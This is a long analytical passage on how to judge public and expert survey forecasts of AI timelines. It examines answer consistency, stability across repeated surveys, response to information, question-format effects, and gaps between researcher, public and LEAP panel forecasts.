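Few surveys publish how many respondents give inconsistent probabilities. *Touching beliefs*, a paper on a touchscreen survey, reports that 9.3% gave inconsistent answers about whether they would go to the market within two days and within two weeks. Only 1.3% and 1.7% were inconsistent on the chances of living another 10 or 20 years with and without diabetes. The 9.3% figure is more relevant here because the market question has the same structure as one about AI by 2030 and by 2040, though AI is a much less familiar subject than shopping.

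No survey of when AI will arrive appears to have published a failure rate. The closest figure comes from the survey by Dreksler and colleagues on AI with subjective experience. Its data cleaning seems to have removed about 5% of forecasts, some for reasons other than inconsistency.

The rate also depends on how strictly researchers score the answers. Sinayev and Peters count answers as consistent if the chances of an event and its opposite add up to more than 90% and less than 110%. The test in *Cognitive Abilities, Monitoring Confidence, and Control Thresholds Explain Individual Differences in Heuristics* requires exactly 100%. Someone who says 33% for an accident and 65% for no accident passes the first test and fails the second, though she probably only rounded her answers.

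The test is poor at finding empty answers. A person with no idea who says 50% for every year passes it. Someone who clicks at random on the seven ranges of the 2018 survey for three different years has about a one in four chance (84 in 343) of giving answers that never fall. Dropping everyone who fails would also exclude a person who thinks hard about each year but slips once.

Dropping failures also removes the less numerate more often than others, because numeracy predicts consistency. If their views differ, the result will shift. Suppose that in a sample of 1,000, the more numerate half puts the chance of HLMI by 2040 at 40% on average and the less numerate half puts it at 60%:

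| Screening | Kept from more numerate half | Kept from less numerate half | Mean estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 500 | 500 | 50% |
| Light (5% and 30% fail) | 475 | 350 | 48.5% |
| Heavy (30% and 78% fail) | 350 | 110 | 44.8% |

Light screening barely changes the estimate, but heavy screening lowers it by five points even though nobody has changed their mind. The heavy example removes 54% of the sample, which is realistic for some research. Enke and Graeber used comprehension questions and attention checks to screen out 53% and 54% of prospective participants in two of their experiments. That is reasonable for studying how people think, but pollsters who did the same could no longer claim that their results describe the public.

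The direction of the bias is hard to predict. In the 2018 survey, Americans with technical degrees gave lower probabilities than others, so dropping the less numerate would probably have lowered the estimates. In Sweden, education did not correlate significantly with the dates people gave for any of the six developments, so the same screening might have changed the dates very little. Pollsters can show readers how much the screening matters by publishing results both with and without the people who failed it.

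## Test whether the answers behave like beliefs

A person's probabilities can be consistent with one another at one moment without reflecting what she believes, so a researcher also has to look at how they change over time and what else she says and does. If they reflect her beliefs, they should stay stable when she learns nothing new, change when she learns something relevant, and have some connection with her plans or the policies she wants.

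Few researchers have applied these tests to public estimates of when transformative AI will arrive. Economists and psychologists have applied them to estimates on other topics since the 1990s, and ordinary people's probabilities often do fairly well on them.

### Older Americans' chances of living to 75

In 1992 the Health and Retirement Study asked Americans for their chances of living to 75 and to 85, on a scale from 0 to 10. In 1994 it asked them again, on a scale from 0 to 100. *The Predictive Validity of Subjective Probabilities of Survival* (Hurd and McGarry, 2002) compared the answers of about 11,000 people aged 46 to 65 with what happened to them between the two interviews.

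In those two years, 183 of them died. In 1992, those 183 had put their chance of reaching 75 at 45% on average, compared with 65% for the survivors. Much of the difference reflects illnesses that people already knew about, but the answers still predicted deaths after the researchers allowed for age, income, smoking, particular diseases and how healthy people said they were.

The answers also changed in response to relevant news. A woman whose mother died before the age of 75 lowered her estimate of her own chance of reaching 75 by about 12 percentage points and of reaching 85 by 20. If her mother died between 75 and 85, only her estimate for reaching 85 fell significantly, by 8 points. A cancer diagnosis lowered people's estimates of their chance of reaching 75 by 11 points. A parent's death had no significant effect on how people rated their current health, so people weren't simply restating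 their health when they estimated their chance of survival.

The evidence that people's answers are steady is weaker. Only 27% of people gave the same chance of living to 75 both times, although the average fell by little more than a point. Some of the changes must come from the new scale, since nobody could answer 73% on the old scale from 0 to 10. Four fifths of the identical answers were 0, 50 or 100%, and someone who says "fifty-fifty" because they have no idea can give the same answer for years. Repeating an answer is therefore poor evidence of a belief unless the person also changes it when they have reason to.

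In 1992, 21% of people chose the midpoint, 50%, and they died at about the same rate as people who answered between 3 and 7. Hurd and McGarry took this to mean that people who chose 50% held beliefs close to it. But people with no idea of their chances of survival would also be likely to die at about the average rate, so the result doesn't show how many of those who chose 50% had no idea.

These probabilities also correlate with what people do. Bruine de Bruin and Fischhoff (2017) review their work with economists in *Eliciting Probabilistic Expectations*. They report that people in the study who gave themselves lower chances of survival were more likely to retire early and to claim their state pension early. They also describe an experiment in which participants chose between a fixed payment and an investment that rose with inflation. The researchers raised or lowered the payment until each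 person switched, and promised to pay two randomly picked participants what they had chosen. The payment at which people switched varied with the inflation they expected, as economic theory predicts.

### Teenagers' chances of pregnancy, arrest and death

In 1997 a US survey asked about 3,500 teenagers, most of them 15 or 16, for the "percent chance" that various things would happen to them. Bruine de Bruin, Parker and Fischhoff (2007), in *Can Adolescents Predict Significant Life Events?*, compared the answers with later rounds of the survey. Teenagers who gave higher probabilities of becoming pregnant, being arrested or finishing school were more likely to report later that it had happened. Correlations between the stated probabilities and the reported events ranged from 0.27 to 0.64.

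A few facts about each girl predicted pregnancy better than her own estimate did. *How well can adolescents really judge risk?* (Persoskie, 2013) used the same survey to compare girls who became pregnant within a year with girls who didn't. If you pick one girl at random from each group, there is a 65% chance that the one who became pregnant gave the higher probability, compared with 50% for guessing. A simple score made from four facts, such as whether she had already had sex, raises this to 87%, and adding her own estimate to the score doesn't improve it. More than half of the girls who became pregnant had put their chance at 0%.

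On average, the teenagers put their chance of dying at 18% within a year and 20% by age 20, when the true risk was below 0.1% a year. The two answers are also inconsistent, because an 18% risk every year would mean a 55% chance of dying within four years (1 − 0.82⁴).

Even so, teenagers who gave higher probabilities of dying reported more concern about their health and safety and more risky behaviour, both at the time and as young adults. *Adolescent Expectations of Early Death Predict Adult Risk Behaviors* (Nguyen, Villaveces and colleagues, 2012) reported a similar link for teenagers' expectations of living to 35. Researchers could therefore learn something about a teenager's life from how her answer compared with others', even though the average answer was almost no help in estimating how many teenagers would die.

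### Would people give the same answer about AI twice?

A pollster can test whether people's answers are steady only by asking the same people again, because two surveys of different people can produce the same median even if everyone's view has changed. Apart from the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which regularly re-interviews its members, nobody appears to have published such a test for dates or probabilities of AI's arrival. Fors Connolly and colleagues, reporting on their Swedish survey, wrote that the reliability of the public's guesses about AI still needs study.

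In the 1960s, the political scientist Philip Converse analyzed a survey that had asked the same Americans the same policy questions in 1956, 1958 and 1960. On a typical question, about 13 in 20 people took the same side in two successive interviews, compared with the 10 in 20 expected if everyone had answered by tossing a coin. Converse concluded that many people had no opinion and made up an answer when the interviewer asked. Political scientists call such answers non-attitudes.

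In the simplest version of his model, some people have a fixed opinion and everyone else answers at random. Then

share with an opinion = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

With 65% observed agreement and 50% chance agreement, the share is 30%.

The same formula could be applied to the 2018 survey's question about HLMI if somebody asked it twice. The question had seven answers, so chance agreement would be much lower, perhaps 20%. If half the sample chose the same range a month later, the formula would put the share with an opinion at 37.5%. That would be too low, because a person who thinks the chance is about 60% might choose 40–60% one month and 60–80% the next. Christopher Achen, another political scientist, made a related objection to Converse in 1975, arguing that much of the instability came from vague questions rather than from people having no opinion.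 The same objection applies to questions about "AGI" that don't define it.

One recent study gives an idea of how many people answer questions about AI with no particular view in mind. Battiston, Boffa and colleagues (2026), in *Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue*, surveyed 11,418 people in the United States, Germany and Italy in late 2024. When asked for a figure, 90% of people predicted that AI would change employment (66% expected a fall and 24% a rise). When asked to say in their own words how automation and AI would affect work, 30% answered "don't know" or wrote something the researchers' software couldn't classify. Some of the 30% may have just disliked typing, so the share with no view could be smaller.

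### Do the answers move with the news?

The public's expectations as a whole have moved in the direction one would expect. The Sentience Institute's survey found that people expected sentient AI sooner in 2023, after ChatGPT's release, than they had in 2021. But *Perceptions of Sentient AI and Other Digital Minds* (2024) reports that moral concern for AI and perceived threat from it also rose over that period. People may have drawn conclusions about timing from ChatGPT, or AI may just have become a bigger and more alarming subject.

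Experiments are better evidence because researchers control what information each participant gets. In Menon and Zhang's experiment, participants read that job-threatening AI would arrive in 2026, 2030 or 2060, then estimated when AI would automate their own jobs and other people's. UC Merced reports that shorter timelines did not meaningfully change these estimates.

A researcher could express such a result as the share of the difference between the dates that carries over into people's answers:

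carry-over = (average year in the 2060 group − average year in the 2026 group) ÷ 34

A carry-over of 0 means people ignored the date, and 1 means they adopted it. If the averages were 2044 and 2040, the carry-over would be 4 ÷ 34, or about 0.12.

A low figure is mild evidence that people don't invent their answers on the spot, because people who have no estimate tend to use whatever number is at hand, and these participants had just read one. The figure could also be low because participants skimmed the text or didn't believe it. A sensible person needn't change her mind much because of one unexplained forecast, so the experiment can't show whether people would respond to strong evidence.

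Appeals to experts may be especially unpersuasive. In AI Impacts' *What happens if you present 500 people with an argument*, the appeal to expert opinion did worst among several arguments at raising people's probability of an AI catastrophe. The most effective arguments were about ordinary human processes getting out of control.

Kestin and Soares (2026) found stronger effects in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*. They surveyed an audience at Harvard in March 2026, before and after a talk about the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Soares, who co-wrote the book and heads the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, spoke for about 13 minutes. Kestin, a physicist, then questioned him for 35 minutes, raising counterarguments, and the audience asked questions for another 13.

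The survey asked for the probability that AI would cause human extinction or permanent, severe disempowerment if companies went ahead largely unimpeded. Respondents chose one of seven ranges. The average, counting each range at its midpoint, rose from 50.5% to 56.9%, and the median answer rose from 40–60% to 60–80%.

| Heard or read about the risk before | People | Raised their answer | Kept it | Lowered it | Average change |
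|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 40% | 0% | +12 points |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 39% | 52% | 10% | +10 points |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 75% | 3% | +3 points |
| Expert level | 10 | 0% | 80% | 20% | −4 points |
| Everyone | 89 | 33% | 61% | 7% | +6 points |

One person had heard nothing before the talk. 29 people moved up and 6 moved down, whereas if they had answered at random the second time, about as many would have moved down as up. Newcomers moved most, as we would expect if the talk gave them reasons the others already knew.

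Social pressure could produce the same pattern. Kestin and Soares note that people who have just heard a speaker argue that AI is an existential risk may feel they ought to report a higher number, even in an anonymous poll. Newcomers would probably feel this most. If people really changed their minds, most of the change should still show up in a poll a month later, whereas answers given out of politeness should revert. But all the published answers come from that evening. There was also no comparison group that heard a talk on something else.

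The audience was unusual too. About 180 people came, 129 answered before the talk and 113 after it, and the researchers could match the before and after answers of only 89 people. Of these, 93% agreed beforehand that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, compared with 70% of US voters in a 2023 poll. The study therefore shows that an evening's discussion can move interested people's answers by one or two ranges. It provides little evidence about the general public and no direct evidence about when people expect AI to arrive.

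The best design would question the same people repeatedly and give only some of them information. *Mortality Risk Information, Survival Expectations and Sexual Behaviours* reports a study of this kind in Malawi, in which people placed up to ten peanuts on a plate to show how likely they thought they were to die within five or ten years. The researchers gave one group information about mortality and asked both groups again shortly afterwards and about a year later. In a similar survey about AI, changes in the group without information would show how much answers vary on their own, and the later round would show whether the effect of the information lasted.

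### Do they go with what people want and do?

The 2026 forecasting study by Karger and colleagues contains the most detailed set of public forecasts and policy views. It also shows that groups with similar forecasts can hold different policy views. The public and the economists gave almost the same probability of moderate or rapid AI progress by 2030, yet the public was about four times as likely to support a job guarantee. The economists strongly preferred targeted measures such as retraining, which 72% supported, compared with 37% for a universal basic income. The public supported both kinds of policy.

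The two groups expected nearly the same AI progress, so their expectations can't explain this gap. They must disagree about what that progress would do to the economy, whether the policies would work, or what governments should do in general. The comparison doesn't show that the public's forecasts are meaningless. To test whether those forecasts are connected with policy views, we would need to check whether members of the public who gave rapid progress a higher probability also wanted stronger measures.

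The public sample's answers are closer to what willing members of the public think after some study than to what most people would say in a telephone poll. The researchers contacted 1,395 people through CloudResearch Connect, a service that recruits paid participants online, and 401 completed the survey between October 2025 and February 2026. Participants received $30, later $40, and could win one of twenty $100 prizes for the best explanations of their forecasts. They also saw background information and historical data.

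Even so, many members of the public seem to have had trouble with the forecasts. The published medians for economic growth are based on forecasts from 261 of the 401 members of the public, compared with 64 of the 69 economists. Karger and colleagues asked people to correct forecasts that contradicted one another and removed some that remained inconsistent, which may explain many of the missing forecasts.

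Experiments also suggest that beliefs about AI and policy views can change separately. UC Merced's *Future Shock or Future Shrug?* (2025) reports that Menon and Zhang's participants who read one of the three dates worried more about technological unemployment than those who read none, but didn't want different policies. *Rage Against the Machine?* (Haslberger, Gingrich and Bhatia, 2024) found almost the reverse among 1,041 working-age adults in Britain. Using generative AI made them more positive about the technology and no more worried about their own prospects, but more supportive of progressive social policy.

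People's stated intentions about AI are a poor guide to what they do. Battiston and colleagues let people choose among three petitions, which they could then sign on Change.org. Almost 43% said they intended to sign one, but only about 3% did. In the group that read no political statement beforehand, about 38% of those willing to sign chose the pessimistic petition, 36% the balanced one and 27% the optimistic one. Among the people from all groups who actually signed, 52% signed the balanced petition, 36% the pessimistic one and 12% the optimistic one. A survey that measured only intentions would have overstated how many people were ready to act, and probably the share of optimists among them.

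It is harder to use actions to test beliefs about AI than beliefs about survival, because it is less clear what a believer should do. A person who expects to die at 70 has a reason to claim her pension early. A person who expects HLMI by 2035 might save more, because she could lose her job, or save less, because she expects everyone to be rich or dead. If half the believers do each, savings may not correlate with beliefs, even though every believer is acting on what she thinks. A researcher would have to ask people how they expect AI to affect them, as well as when they expect it to arrive.

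No published study appears to compare people's estimates of when AI will arrive with their savings, training or choice of career. The most promising place to start is the question Menon and Zhang asked people about their own jobs, because job outcomes differ from person to person, while all HLMI forecasts are about the same event. Researchers could check in five years whether the people who expected to lose their jobs to AI soonest had lost them, as they did with forecasts of survival and pregnancy.

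### When answers express a feeling

People may also answer to express approval or fear. Because feelings last and fearful people avoid things, such answers can stay consistent over time and match people's behaviour. They could therefore pass two of the tests even if they don't reflect any belief about timing.

Even good lay estimates partly reflect how people feel. *Subjective life expectancy and actual mortality*, a study of more than 2,000 older Dutch workers, found that people considered their health and family history when estimating how long they would live. But people who were more satisfied with life and more confident in their abilities also expected to live longer.

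A pollster can look for this by asking about both welcome and unwelcome results of the same technology. Someone who thinks AI is improving fast should give fairly high probabilities both to AI that cures diseases and to AI that escapes control. Someone who is cheering for AI will give a high probability to the cures and a low one to the loss of control, and someone who fears it will do the opposite. A person can have good reasons to think capable AI will be safe, so the test isn't perfect, but a sample in which almost everyone rates one result likely and the other unlikely would be suspicious.

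### Differences can be informative when levels aren't

The teenagers' estimates of their risk of dying suggest a reply to both objections. Suppose that everyone's answer is distorted in the same way:

answer = a + g × belief

where a is a constant that everyone adds and g is positive. The level of the answers is then wrong, but people with higher beliefs still give higher answers. A reader can learn who expects AI sooner, or which kind of AI a group expects first, without trusting any single figure.

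In the Swedish survey, people who said they knew more about AI were less likely to belong to the group that doubted most of the developments in the questionnaire. If everyone had answered at random, knowledge wouldn't have made a difference. But the difference could still reflect feelings rather than beliefs, since people who like a technology tend to learn about it.

The reply also depends on the distortion being the same for everyone. Suppose that in two groups, everyone with a view puts the chance of HLMI by 2035 at 20%. In one group 10% of people have no idea and answer 50%, and in the other 40% do. The first group's average is 23% and the second's is 32%. The second group would seem to expect HLMI sooner, although the groups differ only in how many people have no idea. Readers comparing groups should therefore check whether the pollster reports "don't know" answers and answers of exactly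 50% for each group separately.

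## Compare with surveys of AI researchers

GovAI compared public and AI researcher forecasts in 2018 and found that the public expected high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) much sooner. The public's average curve reached a 50% chance of HLMI in 2026, while the curve for researchers surveyed in 2016 reached it in 2061. But a larger comparison in 2025 found that the public expected slower progress than experts did on most questions.

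Before drawing conclusions from a gap between two groups' estimates, a reader should check that both groups answered the same question, in the same format, at about the same time, and that their answers were combined in the same way. GovAI combined answers the same way as the 2016 survey but asked a different question.

### How three answers become one date

The researchers behind both surveys fitted a gamma curve to each person's three answers, then took the mean of everyone's probabilities for each year.

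The 2026 date is consistent with the median answer of 54% for 2028. The average curve starts at zero in 2018 and passes close to the mean answer for 2028, which was also 54%, so it crosses 50% a little before 2028. A straight line between those two points would cross in 2027, but the fitted curves climb faster at first, which moves the crossing to 2026.

No respondent answered a question about a year before 2028, so the exact date depends on the shape of the fitted curves. GovAI also left its survey weights out of this calculation because it had trouble combining them with its method for estimating uncertainty.

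An average curve can reach 50% in a different year than a typical person would give, and other points on the curve can differ much more from that person's estimates. Suppose three people give HLMI a 50% chance of arriving within 5, 20 and 100 years respectively, and each thinks the chance of arrival is the same every year until it happens. The table compares the average of their curves with the middle person's curve.

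| Chance of HLMI | Average of the three curves | Middle person's curve |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | after 4 years | after 6 years |
| 50% | after 18 years | after 20 years |
| 80% | after 86 years | after 46 years |

The average reaches 20% early because of the most optimistic person. It reaches 80% late because the most sceptical person's curve must first climb to about 45%. A reader who sees only the average might think everybody is very unsure, when the three people mostly disagree with one another.

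### Researchers contradict each other too

*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues) reports the largest survey of this kind, the 2023 round of the Expert Survey on Progress in AI. It covered 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI conferences or in a leading journal. The survey defined high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) as existing when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". Respondents were asked to consider whether this was feasible, regardless of whether anyone would adopt it. Their averaged forecast reached a 50% chance of HLMI in 2047.

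Other researchers in the same survey estimated when machines would be able to do every occupation better and more cheaply than people. Their combined forecast gave a 50% chance of this by 2116. An occupation is more or less a bundle of tasks, so this date ought to be close to the one for tasks, but the gap has appeared in every round of the survey.

| Year of survey | 50% for all tasks | 50% for all occupations | Gap |
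|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 2136 | 75 years |
| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 | 104 years |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 years |

Grace and colleagues don't know what causes the gap, but they point out two differences between the questions. Only the question about tasks included an instruction to assume that science would continue without major disruption. People who got the question about occupations had first given dates for truck drivers, surgeons, shop assistants and AI researchers, and had thought of a job that would be among the last to be automated. The second difference seems the more promising explanation. Someone who has just pictured one of the hardest jobs to automate will give a later date for all jobs, much as Americans became more cautious about AI when YouGov asked them about particular kinds of work.

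The question format also mattered. Half the researchers gave probabilities for fixed years, and half gave years for fixed probabilities. For HLMI, the first group's curve reached 50% after 34 years and the second group's after 17. *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* (Adamczewski, 2024) reports a similar gap in the raw answers. The median researcher with fixed years gave HLMI a 50% chance within 40 years, while the median researcher with fixed probabilities answered 20 years. The survey of Americans about AI with subjective experience had found hardly any difference between the formats at the 50% mark, so expertise in AI does not obviously protect against this effect.

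A few typed answers were so large that the mean waiting time for a 90% chance of HLMI was about 457,000 years, while the median was 50 years.

### Matching what can be matched

In 2018, the public answered only fixed-year questions, so the better comparison is with the 2023 researchers who also got fixed-year questions. The table shows both groups' mean answers.

| Chance of HLMI within | Public, 2018 | Researchers, 2023 |
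|---|---|---|
| 10 years | 54% | 18% |
| 20 years | 70% | 35% |

Here the format and the way of averaging are the same. The public still looks far more optimistic, even though the researchers answered after the release of ChatGPT. Matching the format wouldn't close GovAI's original gap either. The published date for researchers combines both question formats, and the fixed-year format gives later dates, so comparing only fixed-year answers would move the researchers further from the public.

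The remaining difference is the definition, which was stricter for the researchers. Nobody has measured how many years this difference adds, but switching from tasks to occupations moved the researchers' own date by 69 years, about twice the 35-year gap between the public and the researchers in GovAI's comparison. A difference in wording could therefore explain the whole gap.

The statement "researchers expect HLMI in 2047" leaves out the survey's result for occupations and matches almost no individual researcher's forecast. Adamczewski found that the result for tasks has circulated far more widely than the result for occupations. He pooled the two and took the median curve instead of the average, which gave a 20% chance of full automation by 2048 and an 80% chance by 2103. He is unsure that the median is the better choice here. He more strongly recommends showing how much individual researchers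 differ. For 2048, the middle half of them gave probabilities from 1% to 60%.

He also criticised the curve fitting. A gamma curve has only two adjustable numbers, so in general it can't pass through three answers. One researcher gave a 90% chance within 150 years, but the fitted curve showed 99.98%. Such errors change the average very little, so they are a weaker reason to doubt the published dates than the effects of wording and format.

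*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* raises a different doubt, that experts habitually place AGI some 15 to 25 years ahead whenever they are asked. The Expert Survey is partial evidence against this. Its forecast for when AI could do all tasks was 45 years away in 2016, 38 in 2022 and 24 in 2023, whereas a habit would have kept the distance steady. However, the 2023 figure falls within the habitual range, so the next round will be more informative than the last three.

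Like the public polls about the pace of AI, some results from newer surveys of researchers don't include dates. For example, Sandle (2026), in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*, reported that more than half of the researchers in a new survey favoured slowing or stopping frontier AI development.

### When both groups answer the same question

The simplest way to compare experts and non-experts fairly is to ask them the same question, as the computer scientist Toby Walsh did in a survey that GovAI cites. The median expert saw a 50% chance of HLMI by 2061, and the median non-expert by 2039. This 22-year gap is smaller than the 35-year gap GovAI found, but still large. However, Walsh's non-experts were readers of a news article about AI, and people who choose to read about a technology may well expect more of it than people who don't.

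Dreksler and colleagues put the same questions about AI with subjective experience to AI researchers and to a sample of the public. The average curves for the two groups almost coincide:

| Chance that AI with subjective experience exists by | AI researchers | Public |
|---|---|---|
| 2100 | 71% | 71% |
| 2150 | 79% | 77% |
| 2200 | 83% | 80% |

Within each group, the question format made a much bigger difference than that. For 2100, researchers averaged 66% when given fixed years and 77% when given fixed probabilities, and the public averaged 64% and 78%. A newspaper that compared the public's fixed-probability answers with the researchers' fixed-year answers would have reported a 12-point gap, even though the two groups' averages differ by only one or two points when the format is the same.

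Knowing how to build AI may not help people judge whether it feels anything, so this agreement may not extend to HLMI. But it does show that the public doesn't always predict earlier dates than researchers do, and that a matched design can detect agreement.

### The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel

The most thorough matched comparison is the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which the Forecasting Research Institute launched in June 2025. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes its design and first three rounds. About once a month, panellists answer five or six questions, each with background information, current figures where they exist and rules for deciding the outcome. The more accurate forecasters can win prizes.

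The expert group had 339 members: 76 computer scientists, 76 people from AI companies, 68 economists and 119 policy specialists. There were also 60 superforecasters and about 1,400 members of the public.

These members of the public are unusual because they like forecasting enough to keep coming back. The institute invited about 2,600 people who had been highly engaged in its earlier projects, some of which had lasted for weeks. It then recruited more Republicans over 50 and more people with no education beyond high school, and weighted the answers to match the US population on age, gender, race, income, education and party. Weighting can correct for having too few older Republicans, but not for the participants' interest in forecasting. The typical member of the public spent 29 minutes on each survey and was paid $8 for it.

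Murphy and colleagues checked whether careless or confused members explained the public's results. Some members had accuracy scores from other studies, so the researchers correlated these scores with each LEAP forecast. The correlations were weak, between −0.2 and 0.27, and even the strongest would explain only about 7% of the variation in people's answers (0.27²). Less accurate members expected faster progress on driverless cars and AI-discovered drugs than more accurate members did, but less investment in AI and less use of AI companions. Dropping the poor forecasters would therefore not have moved the public's forecasts consistently towards faster or slower progress.

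This is reassuring about the people in the panel. But it compares engaged people with other engaged people, so it can't show what people who ignored the invitation or never joined such a site would have said.

### How far apart the groups are

The public expected less progress than the experts in 71% of the 68 forecasts that Murphy and colleagues could compare, and more progress in 21%. The table gives some of the largest gaps. The first four rows are medians and the last two are averages.

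| Forecast | Experts | Public |
|---|---|---|
| Best AI score by the end of 2030 on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems | 75% | 50% |
| US work hours assisted by generative AI in 2030 | 18% | 10% |
| US ride-hailing trips in driverless cars in 2030 | 20% | 12% |
| Sales of newly approved US drugs in 2040 that come from AI-discovered drugs | 25% | 15% |
| Chance that AI's impact by 2040 at least equals that of electricity | 63% | 43% |
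| Chance that AI's impact by 2040 at least equals that of the Industrial Revolution | 32% | 22% |

Expert and public forecasts overlap a lot, even though their medians differ. Murphy and colleagues consider random pairs of one expert and one member of the public. They calculate the share of pairs in which the expert expects more progress, minus the share in which the member of the public does. The difference was 16 percentage points on average. If ties are rare, the expert expects more progress in about 58 pairs out of 100 and the member of the public in 42, so knowing that someone is an expert tells you only a little about their forecast.

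The question in the last row is close to a question about transformative AI itself, and the public put the chance at 22% by 2040. In 2018, the public gave HLMI a 70% chance by 2038. The samples differ, but a person could consistently hold both views if she expects capable machines to arrive well before society changes.

The public expected less AI progress than experts did, and its forecasts were less accurate. Todd (2026), in *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts with the previous 18 months of progress and found that both groups had underestimated it, the public by more.

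### Which experts?

A comparison with experts also depends on which experts the survey included. In autumn 2005, Bruine de Bruin, Fischhoff and two colleagues asked specialists how likely the H5N1 bird flu virus was to start spreading efficiently between people within three years. The median answer was 15% among medical experts and 60% among experts from other fields. A journalist could have described the public as too calm or too frightened, depending on which group they used for comparison.

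LEAP's four expert groups show no such split. Murphy and colleagues compared every pair of groups on every suitable forecast and found a statistically significant difference in 32 of 408 comparisons. Chance alone would produce about 20. With only 68 to 119 people in each group, the test could easily miss modest differences, but it would very likely have detected a split like the one over bird flu.

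Individual experts disagree widely. A quarter of them thought AI-discovered drugs would bring in at least half of the sales of newly approved US drugs in 2040, and another quarter thought 10% or less. Their fields don't explain this disagreement, but other characteristics may. Grace and colleagues report that in all three rounds of the Expert Survey, researchers who took their first degree in Asia expected HLMI significantly sooner than those who took it in North America.

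### Asking the same people again

In LEAP's first round, panellists divided 100% among the levels of a "technological Richter scale" to show how much impact they thought AI would have by 2040. The writer Nate Silver devised the scale, on which credit cards are a 7, electricity is an 8, agriculture is a 9 and the rise of humans is a 10. Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports the panel's new answers from April and May 2026, about nine months later.

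| Group | Average expected level, 2025 | Average expected level, 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | 7.86 | 8.06 | +0.20 |
| Superforecasters | 7.50 | 7.89 | +0.39 |
| Public | 7.18 | 7.25 | +0.07 |

A person's expected level is the sum of each level multiplied by the probability she gives it. A rise of 0.39 is equivalent to a typical superforecaster moving 39 percentage points of probability up one level. For the public, the equivalent is 7 points.

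The averages don't show that individual answers moved in both directions. Of the people who answered twice, 74% ended within one level of their first answer, 15% rose by more than a level and 11% fell by more than a level. If nine months of news had moved everyone's estimates in the same direction, hardly anyone would have fallen that far. Some of the movement must be the ordinary inconsistency of people, including experts, when they estimate something they can't know.

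### The AGI question

The same round included a question about AGI, defined as a commercially available system that outperforms 90% of professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks they do. The system may cost no more than five times as much as the human labour. A footnote to the announcement gives a different and harder test, which requires a system to beat top human performance on the vast majority of non-physical tasks. Anyone quoting the result should include the first definition in full.

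LEAP's panellists gave the probability that, before 2100, more than half of the panel would agree that AGI existed, and the year they would expect this if it happened. The median answers were 80% and 2050 for experts, and 80% and 2047 for superforecasters.

"AGI by 2050" therefore assumes that AGI arrives this century. Multiplying the two answers gives the overall chance by a given year, which for 2050 is 0.8 × 0.5, or 40%. The experts' conditional chance reached 75% in 2065, which gives 60% overall. On a straight line between those points, the overall chance passes 50% in about 2057. Multiplying medians is only approximate, but experts probably see even odds of AGI several years later than the headline date.

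The Forecasting Research Institute's announcement gives no AGI date for the public. The closest result is a forecast of when AI will succeed 80% of the time at software tasks that take a human expert eight hours, as measured by the organisation METR. The median date was 2028 for superforecasters, 2030 for experts and 2037 for the public.

For the end of 2026, though, the three groups nearly agreed. The public expected AI to manage tasks of 3 hours, and the others expected 3.4 or 3.5. The record was 1.5 hours when the survey opened in April. The public's medians therefore imply that task length will double in about eight months, then take roughly another decade to grow from 3 hours to 8. Many people may have worked out the first answer from the record they had just read, then guessed something like "ten years or so" when asked for a date. That explanation is likelier than many of them expecting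 a sudden slowdown.

### A share of votes reported as a probability

A survey's reported probability may not match the question that respondents answered, as happened with one LEAP question. Panellists read descriptions of slow, moderate and rapid AI progress, then estimated what percentage of LEAP panellists would, at the end of 2030, choose each description as the best match for what had happened. The average expert answered 23% for rapid progress and the average member of the public 26%. The first version of the paper by Murphy and colleagues reported the experts' figure as a 23% chance of rapid progress.

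A share of votes and a chance are different things, as the blogger titotal showed with worked examples. Suppose a panellist thinks that if progress is rapid, 85% of the panel will say so, and that if it isn't, 20% will say so anyway. Then

expected share = chance of rapid progress × 85% + chance of anything else × 20%

If a panellist puts the chance of rapid progress at 23%, her expected share is 35%. A panellist who gives 23% as her expected share must put the chance of rapid progress at only about 5%. The best answer also depends on the scoring rule. If the penalty grows with the square of the error, the first panellist does best to answer 35%, the average of the two cases weighted by their chances. If it grows in proportion to the error, she does best to answer 20%, the share in the likelier case.

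Hardly anyone will have done this calculation in the middle of a survey. The descriptions ran to more than three pages, and nothing at the end reminded people what they had to estimate. One superforecaster on the panel later said he had misread the question. The 23% is probably a mixture of probabilities and vote shares, and nobody can now separate them.

The institute corrected the wording in the paper and in its post *Introducing LEAP*. Its researchers told titotal that they had asked about votes because they can count votes in 2030 and score the forecasts, whereas people may never agree on whether progress was "rapid". They also said that the error had little effect on the paper's main findings. Both points are fair, and the main findings do rest on many other questions. But this question was one of the few in the survey about AI progress as a whole, so it was one of those that others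 were most likely to quote.

As a rough check on the public's LEAP estimates, Karger and colleagues' study of AI's economic effects asked the public for the chances directly. Respondents gave rapid progress an 18% chance, compared with 26% in LEAP. You would expect the LEAP figure to be higher if some people were forecasting votes and thought the panel might call progress rapid when it wasn't. But the samples and exact descriptions differed, so the gap is only weak evidence that this happened.

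### Why the public went from faster to slower

In 2018, the public appeared to expect faster AI progress than researchers did, but in 2025 and 2026 it appeared to expect slower progress than experts did. The respondents and questions differed between these comparisons, and AI had improved.

The change in who answered probably explains little. LEAP's public is more engaged than YouGov's 2018 sample, but the accuracy check found no sign that better forecasters expect consistently slower progress. In 2018, Americans with technical degrees gave figures for 2028 that were 7 points lower, but this is much smaller than the 36-point gap. LEAP's experts include economists and policy specialists as well as computer scientists, but these groups largely agreed.

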